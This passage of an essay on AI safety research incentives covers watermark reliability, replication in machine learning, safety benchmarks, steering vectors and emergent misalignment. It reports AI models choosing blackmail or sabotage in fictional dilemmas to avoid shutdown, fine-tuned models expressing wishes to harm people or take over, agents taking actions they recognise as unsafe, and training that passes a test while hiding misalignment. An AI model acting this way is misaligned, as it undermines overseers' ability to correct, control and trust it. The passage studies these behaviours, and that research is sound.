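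Developers also deployed these text watermarks before anyone had publicly established how often their detectors flag human writing as AI-generated. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested the published SynthID detector and their own reconstruction of textGrain with 1,000 keys. For many watermarks, the 1% false positive rate is guaranteed only as an average over all possible keys, but a developer uses one key for everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a developer with the bad key wrongly flags one human text in ten. For textGrain, the average false positive rate was near 1%, but some keys had rates well above that.

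Operators of SynthID's detector set its threshold by running it on a sample of human text, so the target false positive rate holds only for similar text. When Dao and colleagues tested the detector on Python code, the rate exceeded the 1% target for every key. A developer could reduce this error, which comes from distribution shift, by calibrating on code as well. Google and Anthropic keep their settings secret, so nobody outside the companies can say how often their detectors wrongly flag human text.

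For watermarks whose false positive rate is guaranteed only on average across keys, Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter threshold. If the average rate is at most 0.0025%, then at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise those keys alone would raise the average above 0.0025%. The stricter threshold makes the detector miss more watermarked text, though they found the loss small for most methods. This is ordinary reliability work on a known technique, and academics did it after developers had deployed the technique.

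### Who does the research

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With a language model's help, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. When they divided the credit for joint papers, this research made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for it than any of the six universities.

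Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for risky uses of AI, in subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in only 4% of all company papers and 6% of university papers. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid publicising harms from their own products. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the universities' share was only slightly higher. Academics lack data on how people use deployed systems, and they may also expect little credit for studying risky uses.

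Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, although developers rely on both every day, so the number of papers on a technique is a poor guide to whether anyone uses it. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports developers issue with new models, which often contain the results of pre-release safety checks.

Delaney and colleagues looked more closely at three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches. For each approach, they asked what a company would gain in reputation, regulatory compliance and usefulness. The five approaches with the most papers differ considerably in usefulness.

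| Approach | Papers | Likely effect on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, by helping engineers understand models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some insights into making models more capable |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Could limit what autonomous systems can do |

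The top and bottom of the table fit the view that commercial value guides developers. Interpretability fits less well, because it had the second-largest number of papers and no obvious near-term payoff. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic, which wrote most of those papers, may simply care about the subject. They also note that interpretability work can be done on smaller models and is easy to publish, reasons closer to the publication-incentives explanation. Since the same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, the match between paper counts and incentives is only suggestive. The counts also cover what companies publish, which may differ from what they deploy.

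### Work that stays inside the companies

Developers have several reasons not to publish a safety method that works. Describing a defence can help attackers get around it, and publishing a method that also improves the product can help competitors. Writing a paper takes time, and a developer's staff may have little need for one. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished because so much of it concerns attacks.

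Selective publication can give outsiders a very inaccurate picture of a company's research. Suppose a developer runs 50 projects on new methods and 50 on the reliability of old ones, and publishes 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Outsiders see 30 papers on new methods and 10 on reliability, and might conclude that the developer cares three times as much about novelty. Such a count would have missed OpenAI's first text watermark, although the company's staff had spent about two years on it.

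The problem may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell across the field between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They also cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

Private testing helps only the company that does it. If one developer discovers that a detector fails on long conversations and doesn't share the result, every other developer has to find this out for itself, and academics may go on improving a method that the first developer has already ruled out.

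### Why developers can't choose what nobody has finished

People who blame publication incentives can accept most of this but reply that developers can choose only among the techniques available to them. A company with an urgent need and a large budget can finish a technique itself, as Google did with its watermark. For many other techniques, no company has felt that need, and the people who might finish them work outside the companies and lack the access or computing power they need.

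Nemecek and colleagues tried to test the watermarks but could run only the open-source version of SynthID-Text, on two freely downloadable models. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. It lowered the correctness of one model's code by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection in code was barely better than chance. These results are weak evidence about Claude or Gemini, whose settings are secret. To test those systems, outsiders would need matched samples with and without the watermark, and a detector that outputs a confidence score.

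Many safety researchers seem to want this kind of practical work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability (how much progress $10 million could buy in two years). They ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, for a product of 19.7. Six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. So if researchers neglect testing, it is probably not because they think it unimportant.

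The experts rated eight areas as important but beyond what $10 million could achieve in two years. All eight involved either security engineering, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, or a deep understanding of how models work. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes for the security work, and subsidised access to the most advanced models for researchers generally. Only 53 of the 515 people they invited took part, and some areas near the top of the ranking had three or four raters, so the exact order is unreliable.

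Watermarking supports both sides of this debate. OpenAI had an accurate tool in 2024 but did not release it. Two years later, a legal duty led it to deploy one, though what academics earn credit for had not changed. But Anthropic could meet the same duty with a version of SynthID-Text because Google had already tested the method on millions of responses and published it. If the law had instead required permanent unlearning of dangerous knowledge in 2025, developers would have had no comparable method to adopt.

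## The view that new ideas deserve the reward, and where the three views part

In 2025, researchers lacked an unlearning method that further training could not undo, so more testing would not have made unlearning ready for use. Defenders of novelty think many safety problems likewise need new methods. They argue that credit for new ideas draws researchers to approaches they would otherwise ignore, and that making today's methods dependable is a poor use of effort if those methods won't work on much more capable systems.

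### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) makes a well-known philosophical argument that a scientific community can do better if its members want credit. He imagines a day in 1787 when an experiment by the chemist Lavoisier slightly changes the evidence about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. The probability of the phlogiston theory drops to 0.49 and that of Lavoisier's rival theory rises to 0.51 (the LessWrong post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* quotes the passage). If every chemist works on the likelier theory, the whole profession switches to Lavoisier's that afternoon. It would be wiser to keep some chemists on each theory, but no individual has a reason to stay with the less likely one unless working in a smaller group offers some benefit.

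Suppose ten research groups can choose between two approaches to detecting when a model lies. If n groups work on an approach, its chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^n) for approach A and 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^n) for approach B. With equal numbers of groups, A is twice as likely to succeed as B, and each extra group helps half as much as the one before. The first group to succeed with an approach gets all the credit for it. If each group is equally likely to be first, its chance of credit is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of groups working on it. In the table, the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

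| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance that at least one approach works | Chance of credit, each group on A | Chance of credit, each group on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 65.9% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 68.8% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.2% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 70.6% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Groups that only want to work on the likelier approach all choose A. If groups want credit, some switch to B, because the first to switch raises its chance of getting credit from 6% to 15%. Switching stops with seven groups on A and three on B, since a fourth group moving to B would lower its chance from 8.5% to 7%. This division is within half a percentage point of the best one, even though nobody planned it.

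Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends giving all the credit to whoever succeeds first, arguing that a second success usually adds little for society. That is often untrue of safety techniques. A second detector that works differently may catch what the first one misses, and a developer may find the original demonstration of a safeguard less valuable than independent confirmation that it holds. Strevens's argument therefore fits first demonstrations much better than reliability work.

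The two-approach example can even count against the novelty norm, because competition for credit spreads researchers only over work that earns enough credit. Suppose B is a reliability study, and success there earns a third as much credit as success on A. The first group to switch would then expect the equivalent of a 5% chance, less than the 6% it already has, so all ten groups would stay on A.

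The models also depend on what scientists know. In a summary of their research, Muldoon and Weisberg (*Division of Cognitive Labor*) report that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes the models' behaviour qualitatively. Roughly, the assumptions are that scientists know how many others are working on each approach and how likely each approach is to succeed. A group that thought B was a third as promising as it really is would also expect a 5% chance and stay where it was. Safety researchers outside the developers often lack both kinds of information, because so much of the work is private.

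### Whether today's methods will last

Suppose a team can spend a year making an existing detector dependable, and the detector then prevents one serious incident a year until it stops working. If the team spends the year on new ideas instead, it has a 20% chance of finding a method that prevents one such incident a year for ten years. The new ideas would prevent two incidents on average, so improving the old detector is better only if it will last more than two years. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the choice depends on how long current methods last.

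Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, expects many safety techniques to have short lifetimes. Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that future AI will probably look very different from current models, and that many practical approaches "will definitely break at some point". Gao wants researchers to fully understand how neural networks work. People who understand why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. Without that understanding, they are like a programmer who changes settings until a bug disappears and doesn't know when it will come back.

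Gao was replying to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had just announced a move from this goal to work with more measurable uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) expect that if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will be fairly similar to current language models. They also point out that anyone who expects a radical change should be less excited about nearly all experimental safety work, including the ambitious kind, much of which doesn't carry over to new systems either.

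This reply seems right but incomplete. Uncertainty about future AI is a reason to prefer knowledge that applies to many kinds of system, and a new method is not necessarily more general than an old one. Current products also need protection, and a detector that will be obsolete in two years can still stop people from misusing them until then.

### Curiosity and near-term payoff

Nanda and colleagues still want researchers to explore. They recommend following curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress on the real goal. Researchers who can't find one may extend the period once, but after that they should usually move on.

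In the comments, Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to choosing research by its expected impact. Ngo argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" for the biggest breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Requiring work to pay off within ten years would have made this even harder.

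Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the incremental approaches Ngo was criticising. He later added that they include much of what most people would call science. Much of their disagreement is about AI risk. Shah thinks incremental work substantially reduces the risk on average, while Ngo thinks it could help only with luck and is unsure whether much of it does more good than harm. Somebody who shares Ngo's view has a reason to reward deep new ideas even if they rarely succeed.

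Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this goal aside when it began to pursue measurable performance. Ngo admitted that such an explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards.

*In Defense of Curiosity*, by the computer scientist David Bau (2025), makes its case with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, according to Bau, the glassmakers of Murano had learned to make flawless glass and grind it into spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because of the telescope's military potential. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

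A reader objected that Galileo had spent years thinking about the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. Dependable methods also deserve a good deal of credit in the story, because Galileo could not have made those lenses without glass that craftsmen had perfected for spectacles. We also can't infer from one famous success how many curious people found nothing, which a funder would need to know.

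Potts (2025), a linguist at Stanford, gives examples from AI research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Potts also argues that studying how models work has already improved them. For example, researchers who examined how models keep track of word order found better ways to represent it, which helped later models handle much longer texts.

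Potts was less positive about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that interpretability did not yet have a success story there. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to look inside the model. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on hostile testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

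Evidence since then has helped both sides. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than the field thought. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. If this also holds for language models, some researchers gave up on full understanding too early. But Cammarata reached this result by re-examining old evidence that most of the field had accepted, which is close to the kind of checking that the novelty norm discourages.

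Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science, as Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026. The team has used interpretability to investigate why Claude models misbehaved in real incidents, so Potts's remark that success stories are missing is probably out of date. Those investigations draw on years of research that had no such immediate use, but that doesn't settle how much more of that research developers should fund.

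### When a proxy task stops measuring progress

Judging research by proxy tasks is risky because, under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score very well on a test full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways that doing well on the task could fail to serve the real goal.

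A good score can mislead even if nobody games the test. Suppose twenty teams each build a detector that catches 80% of lies, and each team tests its detector on the same 100 examples. The best of the twenty will probably score about 87% through luck alone. If the teams publish only that result, readers will think the winning method is better than the others. Only a test on held-out examples, which nobody used to build or choose the detectors, will show that it isn't.

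*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises a related problem with tools that describe a model's internal states in words. A tool might report that a model was "reasoning about being evaluated" when the internal state contains no such reasoning. The description can sound plausible and even be useful, so testing only for usefulness may not catch the error.

Gao would rather measure understanding itself, for example by replacing part of a model with a simulation based on a human-readable explanation and checking whether the model still performs well. But the strongest measures give every existing technique a score of zero, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao notes that this creates an incentive problem. A result that passes a stricter test is real progress even if it looks no more impressive than the last one, but nobody wants to write that paper. To fix this, Gao wants the field to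 value rigour more, as do people who blame publication incentives.

### Whether reviewers favour new ideas at all

Some evidence suggests that the current system penalises the most novel work, although the debate so far assumes that it rewards novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a competition for medical research grants and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

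Random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals happened to go to stricter evaluators, but not that they were worse, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Long-term results help test that second possibility. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied research articles published in 2001 across all the sciences, and counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely to end up among the most cited 1%, but they had no such advantage in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Their citation counts varied more, so some of the reviewers' caution was probably reasonable.

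Neither study is about AI conferences, and preprints should help strange ideas in AI reach readers. But reviewers may have no benchmark for checking a radical idea, and a reliability study may contain no new claim, so peer review could still favour modest variations on existing work over both.

If that is what happens, defenders of novelty and people who want more reliability work disagree less than they think. Conferences could move some credit from minor variations to careful testing without discouraging radical ideas. The risk is that reviewers would reject radical ideas instead of minor variations, because untested ideas are easy to fault for missing evidence.

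### Where the three views part

All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If rewards for novelty make researchers careless, many published safety results should fail when other teams retest them. If most results hold up, carelessness is not the main problem, although the methods could still be unfinished. Defenders of novelty can accept a fair number of failures as a consequence of trying risky ideas, as long as someone finds out which ideas failed.

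It also matters whether the gap between demonstration and use comes from research norms or from the difficulty of the work. Robotics is a useful comparison because companies have had strong commercial reasons to turn demonstrations into dependable machines and have not needed to publish papers. If the work still took them many years, changing publication incentives would probably shorten the gap for safety techniques only modestly.

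The histories of individual techniques can show why developers adopted some and dropped others. The case for blaming publication incentives is strongest if promising methods stalled because nobody had tested them enough. If developers adopted poorly tested methods they needed and ignored well-tested ones they didn't need, their own costs and needs explain more than publication incentives do. If developers dropped methods because careful tests showed that the ideas didn't work, the field needed better ideas.

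Changes to publication rules are the most direct test of the three views. If publication incentives are the main obstacle, giving researchers credit for reliability work should lead them to do more of it, and developers should then use more of the resulting techniques. If researchers do more of this work but developers don't use more of the techniques, the main obstacle is probably developers' costs and needs. Defenders of novelty would be right to worry if the new rules led to more testing but fewer ideas worth testing.

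## Whether published results hold up when others test them

Since about 2017, machine learning researchers have retested many published results, and much of the claimed progress shrank or disappeared. Claims that a new method beats an old one held up least well. Safety research has had far fewer retests, and these mostly confirm that an effect exists, though under narrower conditions than a reader of the first paper might expect. These results only partly fit the idea that rewards for novelty make researchers careless.

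### Luck and tuning in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many of its choices are random and depend on a starting number called a random seed, so two runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different scores. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups, which most readers would take as proof that the groups came from different algorithms.

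According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five random seeds (separate training runs) or fewer, as did their own paper. If one algorithm is better than another by one standard deviation, comparing five runs of each has only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference under the usual statistical assumptions. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 17 runs of each.

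Henderson and colleagues also compared three implementations of the same algorithm, TRPO, using the same network size and task. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher could show an improvement over TRPO, without fabricating any results, by comparing a new method with the weakest of the three.

Unequal tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. Most methods have settings that researchers adjust until the results look good, and they usually adjust their own method more carefully than its rivals. If two methods are equally good and the accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of 50 settings will be about 4.5 points above the average one. A researcher who tries 50 settings for the new method and one for the old will therefore report, on average, a gain of about 4.5 points, even though the methods are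 equally good.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven variants of the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Every variant had the same network design and the same budget for finding good settings. With enough searching, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. Repeating the study would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor, which helps explain why researchers who proposed new variants had not run such a comparison themselves.

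*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found the same result in metric learning, which teaches a network to place similar images close together so that, for example, people can search for photos of the same bird. Many papers had reported more than doubling the performance of a method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods, published between 2006 and 2019, with the same network, 50 rounds of tuning each and ten final training runs. When they combined four trained networks, the 2006 method returned a correct bird first 68.1% of the time, the highest score of the 14. On photos of cars, it scored 81.8%, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method.

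Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the supposed progress to weak comparisons. Some of the low scores for older methods seem to have come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small part of the training examples and set one important parameter to about ten times its best value. Later researchers kept citing those scores instead of running the old methods properly. One widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network for its own method than the competing methods had. In most papers, researchers also checked the test set during training and reported the best result, which left no held-out test.

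### Rebuilding 255 papers

A paper can exaggerate a gain and still describe a method that works. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) examines how often other people can get published methods to work. It reviews Raff's past attempts to implement 255 papers without seeing the authors' code. Raff generally counted an attempt as a success if the new code confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims, with some leeway on exact figures. For example, a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a reported 700-fold one. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

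The usual problem was a missing step, ambiguous notation or an unreported setting, and Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 that drew a reply but only 1 of the 24 that did not. The replies probably supplied details missing from the papers, but they may also have encouraged Raff to keep trying, and people may answer more readily when they know their method works. One successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off.

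Raff's data also provide weak evidence that competition does not make papers worse. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and newer ones were no harder to reproduce than older ones, even though the field grew enormously in that period. Success did not depend on the conference or journal either. If pressure to publish new methods had led authors to leave out more details, the success rate would probably have fallen. The evidence is weak because one person chose the papers and made all the attempts. Many of the papers described popular algorithms that Raff wanted for a software library, and for some of these, lecture notes filled in what the paper lacked.

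Reproduction can also succeed when the result is wrong. Data leakage happens when information that a model should not have at test time gets into its training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe it as a leading cause of errors in applied machine learning and examine its effect on sciences that use a model's accuracy as evidence for a claim. Leakage could easily affect a safety detector too. If half of the detector's test prompts are rewordings of its training prompts, it might get 98% of those right and 70% of the new ones, for a published accuracy of 84%. Anyone who reran the code on the same data would get 84% again, and only replication with new prompts would reveal the 70%.

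Published results in image recognition held up much better in a test of this kind. By 2019 researchers had spent years improving their models on the same two collections of test images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and some of the improvement might have come from fitting those images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that the years of reuse had not caused the drop.

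The ranking held in this case and collapsed in metric learning, I think largely because the claims were of different kinds.

Recht and colleagues compared finished models, and a model that is more accurate on one set of images tends to be more accurate on another. The metric learning papers claimed that a particular component made models better, which can only be shown by keeping everything else the same. Most claims about safety techniques also credit a particular component, and such claims are less likely to hold up when retested.

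### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Retesting a safety technique is of little use if the measure is poor. Researchers often judge these techniques by a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, but some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem across dozens of models.

They first collected each model's scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning in a table, B, with one row per model and one column per test, and put all the columns on the same scale. They then found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most. This single dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. Model i's capability score is

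capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0% means they are unrelated. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| What a high score means | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
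|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Has confidence that matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20% |
| Resists human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
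| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as close to capability as a typical capability test. A developer can raise its score on such safety benchmarks by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

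Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a technique with and without the change on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but think such norms are too weak to rely on. For example, in early work on whether image classifiers can cope with corrupted images, researchers proposed measures that corrected for general ability, but later papers gradually went back to uncorrected ones.

When Ren and colleagues presented the work online in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader objected that the correlations might only describe past models. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training, so safety and capability could rise together without either causing the other. If developers removed knowledge about weapons from their best models, the −88% correlation could become positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations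 are not causal and might not last, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models improve. In this researcher's view, the method works best when all the models had similar training.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge and reasoning in about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between capability and safe choices). Capability had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). In a larger sample of about 40 models, the correlation with safe choices changed to −0.16 and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks to +0.34, although these changes could be chance. Capability still seems to help with some safety measures and not others,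 but the correlation for any one measure can depend heavily on which models researchers include.

Scoring rules can mislead too. R-Judge, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and say which were unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) with recall (R, the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

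F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe would be useless to a developer, because its false positive rate is 100%. But it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, has a different weakness. It counts a model as safe even if the model tried to do harm and failed. Of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. A developer who picked a model by one of these scores could easily get one that does badly on the other.

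Reviews of the wider literature report similar weaknesses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that they covered many risks but that their methods were still immature. For example, 34 ran agents only in isolated test environments, and 24 measured safety without measuring whether the agent was still useful. However, several independent teams found that agents recognise an action as unsafe and then take it anyway. This is a fairly convincing kind of replication because the teams used different tasks and scoring rules.

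Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that part of the difficulty is specific to safety. A weak model may be harmless only because it cannot design a weapon, and whether a capable one causes harm depends on its users and the setting. A benchmark with fixed questions can't determine whether a capable model will cause harm, however carefully researchers build it.

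### Steering: a method with uneven effects

Steering tries to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. In a common version, researchers record the model's internal states on examples that show some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, and on examples that show the opposite. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, v. While the model is running, they add a multiple of it to the internal state, h:

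h′ = h + αv

A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. The method takes little compute, and early results were promising, but nobody had established how reliable it was or how well it worked outside the original conditions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested both.

"Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors" (2024) tested steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. The effect of a vector varied greatly from one input to another, even on inputs similar to those used to build it. For some concepts, much of this variation came from irrelevant biases in the data. Steering often still worked when the prompt changed, but for several concepts, reasonable changes in wording made it fail.

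An average can hide this kind of unevenness. If steering raises a model's honesty score by two points on 80% of prompts and lowers it by three on the rest, the average gain is one point, which looks like a modest success. That average would be accurate and would replicate on similar prompts, but a developer would also want to know about the 20% of prompts on which steering lowers the score, particularly if users can find them. The first demonstrations of steering lacked the reliability work that Tan and colleagues then began.

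### Emergent misalignment: a surprising result that held up

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that further training on a narrow task could make a model behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, its answers to questions about unrelated subjects began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. The result was surprising enough that many other groups soon repeated the experiment with other models and training data.

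*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) is one of the largest retests. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, because any further training can weaken a model's safety training a little. They reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o on all six of their measures, including a rise of 23 percentage points in deception.

The effect was much less common in 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. Only two showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, and that only models with more than 200 billion parameters were affected consistently. But just three of the 12 were that large, and two of those came from the same family, so the threshold is uncertain. The training data also matter. Another group found no emergent misalignment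 in Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, after training it on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training it on medical data.

The retest also drew attention to a weakness in the original evidence. The best-known misalignment rate, 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. The effect was real, but on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance the rate was 6%, less than a third as high.

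Schreiber and Goldstein then identified stopping training early as a possible remedy, because the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs in which misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. However, they treated a model as safe if its difference from the secure-code version was not statistically significant, which is weaker than showing that no misalignment remained. A developer would need many more trials before relying on early stopping.

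Newer models may behave differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that the two most recent were the least susceptible, with one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changing. Among the other six, susceptibility showed no steady trend with release date. All eight gave less coherent answers after the training, so some apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability, since a confused answer can get a low score even if the model's tendencies haven't changed.

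### Passing the test without fixing the problem

A developer can also find that its technique works on one test and nowhere else. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this in its Claude models.

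The researchers first used Claude to generate thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, then trained a model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

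Training on cases like those in the original test improved results on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had this kind of training and a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases.

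Training on quite different material worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations look little like the test, because the assistant is never tempted. Training on about 3 million tokens of them improved the test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. If Claude didn't first rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

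Anthropic had the wider audits because it needed to know whether its products would behave well, regardless of what a reviewer might have thought of the first result. An outside group with only the original test could have published the fall from 22% to 1% in good faith. Anthropic's better method still needs independent confirmation. Kutasov and colleagues developed it on the company's own models and training systems. They warn that other organisations may get different results and call for other developers to replicate the work.

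### Which failures the novelty norm explains

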